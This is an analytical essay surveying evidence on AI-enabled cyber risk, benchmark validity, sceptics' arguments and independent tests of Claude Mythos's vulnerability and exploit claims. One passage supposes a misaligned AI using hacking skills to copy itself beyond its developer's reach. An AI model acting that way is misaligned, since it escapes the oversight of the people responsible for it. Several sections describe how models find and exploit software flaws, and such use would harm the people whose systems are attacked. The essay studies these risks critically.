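A company can monitor how customers use its models, block dangerous requests and close accounts. It has no such control over an open-weight model, because the parameters are published and anyone can run a copy. Users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and nobody can recall the copies.

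In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. It paired two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as reverse engineering, GLM-5.2 did as well as models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's model did as well as one released five months before. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But on one of the long attacks, DeepSeek's model did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when it was released.

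AISI warns that the estimate applies only to hacking and doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the much larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI also gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. When a model stalls in one, the testers can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or failed to sustain a long plan.

The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. That same month, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model whose developer was about to publish its weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that the model reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos became the first model to complete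 it. A criminal who can try repeatedly may care more about that one success than about the average. On ExploitBench, however, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, which the best models did for about half the flaws.

Later estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI and finds GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. All such forecasts assume that Chinese developers keep publishing their best models, and the podcast ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing will soon have to decide how to handle a model of Mythos's class. But such models would still spread if only one leading developer kept publishing, so the premise about spread is better supported than the other three.

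### One flaw against all of them

An attacker needs only one usable flaw, so defenders have to deal with all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one. The attacker then has a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the defenders remove 90 of the flaws, the attacker's chance of finding at least one of the remaining ten is still 40%.

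This calculation assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the code's owners can search it before they release it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier expects this to favour defenders in the long run. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, he imagines that within ten years the tools programmers use to build software will find its flaws automatically, though he calls the interim "kind of scary". He was speaking before Mythos, and he also said that AI got poor results when told simply to break into a network. Zero Energy has made that judgement out of date, but his long-run argument doesn't depend on it.

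Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, discuss the same balance in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*. The programme discloses that Buchanan advises Anthropic, which is a reason to discount his praise for Mythos. Sulmeyer describes a race between attackers using a flaw they know about and defenders finding it, fixing it and distributing the fix. He says "it's pretty open season" if only the attacker knows about the flaw.

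Buchanan adds that AI can help at every stage of an attack. He reached that conclusion in theory by about 2020, after working through the steps that Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency (NSA) had described in a 2016 talk. AI's usefulness at every stage weakens the case for defenders, because searching code before release removes only flaws in code. In the NCSC's annual figures, reported in ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, four methods of entry account for 88% of incidents at large organisations. Two of these are phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, neither of which requires a software flaw.

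Most defenders don't own the code they depend on. Google can search Chrome for flaws before each release, but a hospital has to wait for its suppliers' fixes. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, head of the AI platform Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. A critic named Papadatos answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right, because well-maintained software may become much safer while organisations that run old versions become easier to attack. Even if defenders eventually win, a catastrophe could happen in the meantime.

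### Failing at the same time

In 2017, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but destroyed data. It copied itself from computer to computer, reached more than 100 countries and caused at least $10 billion in damage, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. The case shows how one piece of software can disable organisations with no connection to the original target. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the research organisation GovAI, uses programs that spread in this way to examine what tests of a model's hacking skills imply about the overall risk from cyberattacks.

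The failure of a shared cryptographic method could have even wider effects, because banks and governments might all have to replace it at once. In early December 2026, the NSA called discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

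Repairs can be slow. The same article reports that some services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were still offline a week after an attack that the prime minister called "AI-enabled". But that attack affected one government department, and neither it nor NotPetya is an example of many essential services failing together for months, so the fourth premise has the least evidence.

The autumn of 2026 provided a rough test of the argument. In April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, considered GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model as capable as Mythos. A few weeks before the end of October, more than a month after its release, he wrote that little had visibly changed. What people called "Black October" followed, with a burst of critical vulnerability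 disclosures and a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stood by his view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

Lambert also says that Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to put such a site online and get people to open it. The record so far counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it covers only a few months. By Barry's estimate, GLM-5.3 also may not have quite caught up with Mythos.

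### Why the damage has been limited so far

Attackers with a powerful tool still need a reason to cause a blackout. Criminals usually want victims who can pay, and states often want information. Buchanan himself thinks a state with Mythos would probably use it to enter networks quietly and stay there. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC likewise considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want, although it expects them to work faster and on a larger scale.

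However, this objection applies less well to a war than to peacetime, because motives can change. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that US agencies say placed hackers inside American infrastructure to prepare for disruptive attacks. A government that holds back in peacetime might use that access in a war. The center adds that AI could give the same abilities to groups that care less about retaliation. Such groups have often lacked a skilled team, and AI agents could do part of that team's work. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes autonomous weapons built by militaries as a credible path to catastrophe, and militaries already have both the organisation and a motive.

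Past losses have also been modest by the standards of catastrophe. John Halstead of GovAI told Transformer that NotPetya was potentially the costliest cyberattack in history, and that very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Reaching the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI would take about a hundred attacks as costly as NotPetya. Companies can also restore erased computers from backups.

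Those losses occurred when skilled attackers were scarce, and when a few events cause most of the damage, the largest loss so far is a poor guide to the largest possible. Many victims also rely on the same specialists to recover. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were already strained in October, while most services were still running. If hundreds of large organisations needed responders at once, each might take much longer to recover than past incidents suggest.

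Experts have raised false alarms before. *AI and Cyber*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, compares the alarm over AI with earlier warnings about cyber war and argues that exaggeration diverts attention and money from problems such as Russian aggression and food security. The war in Ukraine supports the comparison. Russia opened the war with a cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat, but Sulmeyer says that nobody really built on that success and that destructive cyberattacks have been much rarer than electronic warfare.

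AISI can now measure abilities that earlier writers had to imagine. How much this matters depends on why the earlier predictions failed. If attackers lacked the skill, AI removes that obstacle, but better tools change less if attackers had the skill and gained little by destroying things. Sulmeyer thinks Mythos could have given Ukraine an advantage, while Buchanan's emphasis on quiet spying fits the second explanation better. According to ITPro, the NCSC has made a testable forecast that British infrastructure will face repeated AI-powered attacks within two years, probably by hostile states.

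### From an outage to a threat to humanity

Even a year-long blackout across a continent would not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because people could eventually recover from it. To threaten humanity directly, the failures would have to reach almost every region, including places that depend little on computers. They would also have to last until stocks of food, fuel and medicine ran out, with engineers unable to run essential services by hand. That would probably require destroying equipment as well as erasing data. Hunger, disease or violence would then have to kill nearly everyone or leave survivors who could never rebuild. Tests of AI hacking do not measure any of these steps.

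Hacking is more likely to threaten humanity by setting off some other danger. The Center for AI Safety points out that victims struggle to identify who attacked them, which could destabilise relations between states. A government might retaliate against the wrong country, and between nuclear powers that could lead to a far worse disaster than the original attack. A state might also use superior hacking to gain lasting control over its rivals. A misaligned AI system might use its hacking skills to copy itself beyond its developer's reach. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra are partly meant to contain unauthorised actions by the model itself, which could occur without a malicious user.

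Each of these routes depends on further premises, about nuclear escalation, permanent political domination or misalignment. They also call for different precautions. Faster patching would protect a hospital from ransomware, but it would do little to stop two governments from misreading an attack. A reliable line of communication between the governments would help more with that.

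## The argument that frontier AI in general is overstated

The existential position and the cyber-catastrophe claim both assume that AI systems are very capable or will become so. People who call AI "overhyped" may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence:

- AI systems cannot do what people claim. A fair trial of the claimed ability would settle this.
- They can do it in tests but not in real work. Deciding this takes evidence from workplaces.
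- They will stop improving before they become much more capable. Past trends and technical arguments bear on this, but nobody can check it yet.
- Companies make the claims to earn money. Evidence of a motive supports this, but it doesn't show whether the claims are true.

The best-known sceptics disagree with one another. Gary Marcus argues mainly that language models are unreliable and that their present design will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do as wide a range of intellectual work as people. He thinks AGI is possible if developers combine neural networks with symbolic AI, the older approach in which programs follow explicit rules. In a January 2026 interview in 아시아경제 (*마커스 "AGI 가능하지만 현 AI는 패턴 인식기일 뿐*), he said he doesn't expect AI to wipe out humanity, but that it could realistically do serious harm through bioterrorism or military misjudgement.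 He worries partly because he has a low opinion of the technology. A month earlier, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he complained that "you can't really align" language models, which may cause harm even after people tell them not to.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, but he rejects their warnings. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the year's break-ins by AI agents on poor human oversight and badly designed containment. He also thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and he has started the company AMI Labs to pursue his own approach.

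Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, considers discussions of AI risk dangerous and privileged if they ignore the harm AI already does to marginalised groups, according to TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, from about 2024. This objection would still apply if AI progress continued. Her 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, *The AI Con*, treats "AI" itself as a marketing term.

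### What a test score measures

A test has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a researcher who defines happiness as the number of times a person smiles per day. The researcher could count every smile correctly and still learn little about happiness.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that people who think AGI has arrived make a similar mistake. Each benchmark, a standard set of tasks developers use to compare models, tests a narrow skill. Developers can also train a model on the benchmark or on very similar material, which raises the score more than the underlying ability.

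A good answer can also come from a process that fails in other cases. In one experiment that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. Measuring only how often they agreed would miss this difference, even though readers most need a warning when the evidence is uncertain.

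A working exploit does the same harm whether or not the model wrote it by recombining patterns. How the model works does affect whether its skill will carry over to unfamiliar problems, but researchers can test that directly.

One such test, ARC-AGI-3, places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it must work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which let it keep notes. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its reasoning between steps. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

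These results make it hard to argue that models do well only on problems they have effectively seen before. They don't show general intelligence, because developers had six months to prepare for this kind of puzzle and the score depended heavily on the harness. The forum post about smiles had argued that the choice of tasks determines the trend, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT models had made almost no progress on an earlier ARC test. The post was right to warn that charts of progress depend on the tasks chosen, but the lack of progress on that test was poor evidence of a lasting limit.

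Arguments over whether a system "is AGI" are also hard to settle because people keep changing what the term means. On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agrees that Huang's claim was closer to marketing than measurement, but accuses Marcus of changing his standard. Marcus had helped write a published definition of AGI, then argued from ten requirements in a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. Nobody can refute a claim whose standard changes with the evidence, so it is more useful to ask about specific abilities. Neither Carlsmith's argument nor the cyber-catastrophe claim depends on a system that meets every definition of AGI.

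### Succeeding half the time

The most widely shared chart of AI progress comes from METR. It ranks tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is shorter because models fail more often on longer tasks. Thompson reports that in February 2026 METR put a new Anthropic model's 50% horizon above 14 hours. By May, the longest 50% horizon was about 16 hours, for Mythos.

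Many people read this as meaning that AI could now do two days of human work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replies that the chart covers only software development and doesn't measure reliable performance. He notes that METR's chart for 80% success has much the same shape but much lower values, and he found no data for 95% or 99% success. He also predicted that Mythos would complete fewer than 20%, and perhaps fewer than 10%, of the online jobs in the Remote Labor Index benchmark. A prediction like this is more useful than a general complaint about hype because a test can prove it wrong.

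Reliability matters so much because the chance of failure grows with each step. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must go right, and success at one step doesn't affect the others. A system that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the job only 11% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the job 90% of the time.

An unreliable model can be of little use in a hospital but very useful to someone attacking the hospital, because attackers can often tell immediately whether an exploit has worked and try again if it hasn't. If a system succeeds half the time, five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success, although failed attempts may alert the defenders. A doctor who receives a plausible but wrong diagnosis may not find out until the patient gets worse.

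The similar shape of the two METR curves also weakens Marcus's reassurance about the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon and that both double every four months. The 80% horizon would then reach today's 50% horizon after two doublings, or eight months. Marcus is right that the 50% figure exaggerates what people can depend on now, but he can't conclude that models will remain unreliable without a reason to think the curves will flatten.

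### More code, but not much more software

Workplace studies avoid some of the problems with benchmarks because they measure what people produce. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, May 2026) combines data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with records of their AI use. It reports how much AI users' activity rose compared with that of similar developers.

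The researchers counted commits, which are saved changes to a program's code. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work with the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The gains were smaller at stages of work closer to the customer. MIT Sloan reports 50% more projects and only 30% more releases. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately but total use did not.

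Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the steps that people still perform. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, neither could replace the other at all. In the formula economists commonly use, if the two kinds of effort carry equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

*output* = (0.5 × *A*⁻³ + 0.5 × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

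*A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. If *A* rises by 180%, to 2.8, and *H* stays at 1, output rises by only about 24%. Even with unlimited AI effort, it would rise by only 26%. The equal weights on AI and human effort are invented, but the example shows how a very capable tool can make a modest difference to the final product.

The finding refutes the view that the amount of code AI writes measures progress. It also refutes the claim that coding tools are useless, since 30% more releases is a substantial gain. The flat use of apps is weaker evidence, because people don't have more time to use apps when developers publish more of them. The limit on output also depends on people still doing the slow steps. If AI takes over reviewing and releasing software, output could rise much further.

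Evidence on profits and productivity also supports this argument but is harder to interpret. 아시아경제 cites a 2025 MIT report, based on 300 public AI projects and surveys, in which 95% of companies saw no visible return on their investment. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Both figures count against claims that an economic revolution is already under way. They are weaker evidence about what AI can do, because a company can use a tool well and still earn no more if its competitors have the same tool and prices fall.

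Weak profits also do not limit the harm AI can do. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, Marcus (2026) counts the "Black October" hacks as a serious harm from AI and says many of its promised benefits have not arrived. He agrees with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the hacks were a "code red".

Share prices are an even worse guide to AI's ability. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) repeats a warning he first gave in August 2023, that generative AI might fail financially, and admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. Three days after that article, on 16 November, Marcus (2026) judged in *Game over, man* that the bubble had popped, and doubted whether Anthropic could get the price it hoped for in its planned stock-market launch. The launch went ahead that Thursday. It was the biggest on record, and the shares surged, according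 to a headline in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Investors could still be wrong about Anthropic's future profits, but price competition could ruin AI companies even while their models keep improving. A crash would matter more for ability if it cut off funding for training new models.

### Will progress stall?

Marcus calls the habit of extending a growth curve indefinitely the "trillion pound baby fallacy". Babies double their weight in about four months, and a 7.5-pound baby who kept doubling at that rate would weigh a trillion pounds at age twelve. He expects AI progress to slow for several possible reasons, including shortages of energy and chips. He also thinks many recent gains came from giving models tools such as code interpreters and automatic checkers, which help most in programming and mathematics. If so, progress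 may slow in subjects where no program can check the answer.

LeCun makes a different argument, that text alone cannot teach a system how the physical world works. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi*, a Vietnamese article from December 2026, goes through his arithmetic. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerve has carried roughly two megabytes a second to the brain. Both come to about 100 terabytes, so LeCun concludes that a small child has already received as much raw data as the largest models.

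LeCun's comparison shows that text isn't the only possible source of knowledge, but not that vision is necessary. Children born blind receive none of the visual data and still learn to reason. Much of what a sighted child sees is repetitive, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Developers can also train models on images or in simulated environments. His argument is therefore a good objection to relying on text alone, but not to AI progress in general.

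Predictions of an imminent stall have a poor recent record. The TechTarget article quotes Jesse McCrosky of Mozilla as saying that generative AI had reached a "plateau", and an anthropologist who studied AI researchers and thought they were "hitting a wall" with the design behind today's models. The ARC-AGI-3 results came later, as did a more surprising result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge developed the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he chose a promising approach and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He wrote the proof in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every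 step. A day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues had discounted earlier AI proofs partly because some open problems remain unsolved because they are obscure rather than difficult. That explanation cannot apply to the Riemann hypothesis. Their other suggestion, that models rapidly recombine existing techniques, might still be true of this proof, which no human yet fully understands. Marcus's point about checkable subjects also still holds, because no tool can verify a business plan or a diplomatic strategy the way Lean can verify a proof.

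After Elon Musk hailed the proof as a sign of superintelligence, LeCun replied that AI still cannot drive a car in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports the objections that the teenagers had already had 17 years of training and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun's example counts against Musk's claim of general superiority, but a system that cannot drive in all conditions could still be dangerous if it can outdo people at research or hacking.

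The critics may also have correctly identified what AI lacked but overestimated how long it would lack it. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar environments into compact symbolic models and expressed their rules in its own shorthand. In a post that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, on a physics forum, Marcus called this vindicating and noted reports that Astra was "a genuine advance". If his diagnosis was correct, a major obstacle to progress has become smaller.

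Even a long stall in AI progress would only postpone the risk that the existential argument describes. Carlsmith's version of the argument covers the period to 2070, and Marcus and LeCun both favour other routes to more capable AI. If one of those routes succeeds, developers will still have to make sure the systems pursue what people intend.

### Warnings as advertising

A warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power to customers. *Against credulous AI hype*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises treating model announcements and their documentation as advertising aimed at customers and investors, though it accepts that not everything in them is false. Coyne (2026) adds in *Cutting Through the AI Hype* that many companies' claims about their current products actually describe what those products might do one day. Buyers who hear that AI may soon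 surpass humanity can easily forget to ask whether the current version works.

Talk of extinction could serve companies in other ways. McCrosky told TechTarget that such talk "becomes very self-serving" when people who build AI use it to argue that philanthropists should pay for building AI well, which the builders want to do anyway. Its effect on regulation may matter more. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* contrasts LeCun's support for open source with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for strict regulation. Strict rules might suit a large company that can afford to comply, especially if its rivals give their models away.

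A sales motive cannot account for all the alarm, because some of the people raising it appear to believe what they say, though that doesn't make them right. McCrosky thinks the concerns are usually sincere. LeCun calls executives' talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" because it terrifies the public, and he considers Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes his own warnings. Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote that employees there "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hinton left Google before speaking about his fears, so a sales motive fits him badly.

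Sceptics also have interests. In June, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reported that LeCun, who was raising $1 billion for his own company, had warned that AI developers faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised prices. Marcus has spent much of his career promoting the approach he says the industry neglected. Ignoring everyone with something to gain would leave readers with few experts to consult.

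A commercial motive is a reason to demand independent checks, and the Riemann proof is an example of what they can achieve. Alpöge works for Anthropic and published the day after its shares began trading. He had told Amodei of the result the previous Sunday, and suggested that he had waited for the launch. Sceptics had good reason to be suspicious, but the timing did not affect whether the proof was correct, and people outside the company could check it line by line. Anthropic had even been too modest in August, when it said it did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof.

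Claims about AI are often hard to verify. Outsiders cannot check a model's hacking ability without access to it, and the company may have good reasons not to publish the flaws it found. No experiment can test a forecast of human extinction. Knowing who benefits from such a forecast may explain why it gets so much attention, but judging whether to believe it requires examining the argument's premises.

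## The claims for Claude Mythos and what independent tests found

Most of the argument about Claude Mythos Preview concerned two of Anthropic's claims. The company announced that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said that Mythos had written 181 working exploits for Firefox in a test where its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had written two. Anthropic's researchers published their evidence for both claims the same day, and outside testers began publishing their own evidence later that month.

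### Thousands of vulnerabilities

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection and gave Mythos a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once and gave each a different file, starting with the files Mythos had rated most likely to contain something interesting. Each copy read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report if it found a flaw. Another copy then judged whether the flaw was real and important.

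This works best for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't access. Existing tools can confirm these automatically, so few false reports remain. Mythos also reported logic errors, such as a login page that admits people it should reject. These are harder to confirm because the program does nothing that a tool would detect as forbidden.

The word "thousands" was an extrapolation. By the announcement, contractors working for Anthropic had reviewed 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched Mythos's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining reports were as good, Mythos had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. But Anthropic sent contractors the most severe findings first, so the reviewed reports may not have been typical of the rest.

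Some critics thought this was far too little evidence. Davi Ottenheimer, in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, searched the 244-page system card, where Anthropic reports its tests of the model, and found no count of zero-days, no list of the flaws and no false-positive rate. Anthropic has since published more. By Ottenheimer's reading of a later update, people had checked 1,752 of the model's 23,019 findings and judged 90.6% of those real. The claim of "thousands" of real flaws therefore looks safe, but it is less certain how many are as severe as Mythos rated them.

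The flaws Anthropic described publicly varied in severity. A 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system let an attacker take complete control of certain servers without logging in. Mythos found it and wrote the exploit with no human help after the first request. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, let an attacker crash machines remotely but not take them over. Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily exploit the FFmpeg flaw. In Linux, Mythos found flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but several thousand scans produced no working exploit for them. It successfully exploited Linux only when it already had an ordinary user's access to the machine.

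The browser claims were the hardest to check. None of the browser makers had patched the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details and published hashes of the documents describing them. A hash proves that the company held a particular file on a particular day, but Carlini and colleagues concede that the file could be empty. They promised to publish the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. They also disclose that, in some of the most serious browser attacks, Mythos built the first part of the exploit alone and researchers then worked with it to make the result more damaging.

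### 181 exploits against 2

The Firefox figure of 181 counts successful attempts, many of which used the same flaws. *Firefox 147*, a description of the test, explains that the model received 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in that version of the browser. Mozilla had already fixed the underlying flaws in the next version. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), a blogger's summary of the system card, puts the number of trials at 250, which would make the success rate 72%. It adds that nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs. Mythos had therefore become impressively reliable at exploiting a couple of flaws.

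The test also left out one of the browser's main protections. According to a footnote in Anthropic's report, the models attacked a stand-in for part of Firefox without its process sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would also have to get through the sandbox. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is still informative, because the older model was also tested without the sandbox and almost always failed.

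In April, outsiders without access to Mythos could not repeat the test. In May, academic researchers supplied harder and more public tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos's results on ExploitBench, for which Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University collected 41 fixed Chrome flaws. A program scores each attempt, so no person or language model has to judge it. Mythos ran code of its choosing on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so on any flaw in the same set-up, although one succeeded on two with its own private software. Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself, and the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts.

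ExploitGym, from a group of universities and a Max Planck institute, covers 898 patched flaws in a wider range of software. Each model had two hours per flaw, with some security protections turned off. Mythos exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Anthropic ran these trials too. Mythos's lead of about ten to one is large, but much smaller than its lead in the Firefox results.

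Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks, mostly of how well models build exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. The estimate isn't fully independent of Anthropic, which supplied some of the scores and created one of the benchmarks that contributed most to Mythos's lead. But the lead also appears in tests designed by others, and Epoch concludes that Mythos was clearly a large improvement at writing exploits. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was only modestly better.

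### What smaller models could find

Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity, was among the first to question Anthropic's evidence. Marcus recommended her thread in his first reaction to the model. He also quoted a friend in cybersecurity who wanted to know under what conditions Mythos had found the flaws and what part people had played. Anthropic's technical report covers some of this, describing the instructions and when people stepped in. But it doesn't compare Mythos with the best existing tools at equal cost, so a reader cannot tell how much of the achievement was new.

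Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the security company AISLE took flaws from Anthropic's announcement and gave the relevant code to eight cheaper models, most of them small or openly available. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, sceptics including Bruce Schneier, Marcus and Cal Newport cited the result widely.

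AISLE's results depend heavily on what it showed the models. It cut out the one function that contained the flaw and told the models that the function handled data from a network. Some prompts also hinted at what to look for. Each model answered a single request, without tools or running any code. Mythos, by contrast, had to find the right function among hundreds of files. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper bound on what the small models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He adds that a good search system would narrow down the code for them, which is true, but narrowing down the code is a large part of finding the flaw.

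The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one model worked out the whole problem from the isolated code, and another worked out part of it. A third, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort concludes that no single model is best at every security task.

A reader named Chase Brower then suggested a better test. He gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE repeated this with six models, three times each. They correctly called the repaired code safe in only 6 of 18 runs, and one model accounted for half of those.

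False alarms like these would make a search of a whole program nearly useless. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program has 10,000 functions and ten contain serious flaws. A model that recognises all ten but also flags half of the safe functions would produce 4,995 false alarms, and someone would have to read about 500 reports to find each real flaw. Recognising a flaw on request is therefore weak evidence that a model could have found it unaided.

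AISLE's later work answers part of this objection. *System Over Model* describes a simple program that scans an entire codebase with small models, and the company says the program detected the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests. In another post, AISLE claims credit for three FreeBSD security advisories in a release cycle in which Anthropic also received credit for three. In a discussion under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort asked readers not to confuse his "toy experiments" on small models with these real discoveries.

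AISLE competes with Anthropic in finding flaws, so it benefits if people believe that the surrounding system matters more than the model. FreeBSD's advisories are better evidence than AISLE's own tests because they come from people outside the company. They suggest that a skilled team without Mythos could find flaws of similar quality, at least in one operating system. AISLE's experiments give much less reason to doubt Anthropic's claims about exploits. The small models could discuss how an attack might work, but AISLE never had them build one, and Fort himself thinks Mythos stands out at building exploits. He doesn't dispute that Mythos is very capable, but he thinks its abilities are less exclusive than Anthropic implied.

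### What practitioners told Reuters

Six weeks after the announcement, a Reuters analysis on CNA concluded that the early fears were "looking overstated". Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought governments' reaction had gone beyond what anyone knew about its real-world effects. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, pointed out that most threats still didn't rely on AI and that ransomware gangs could already complete an attack in under an hour.

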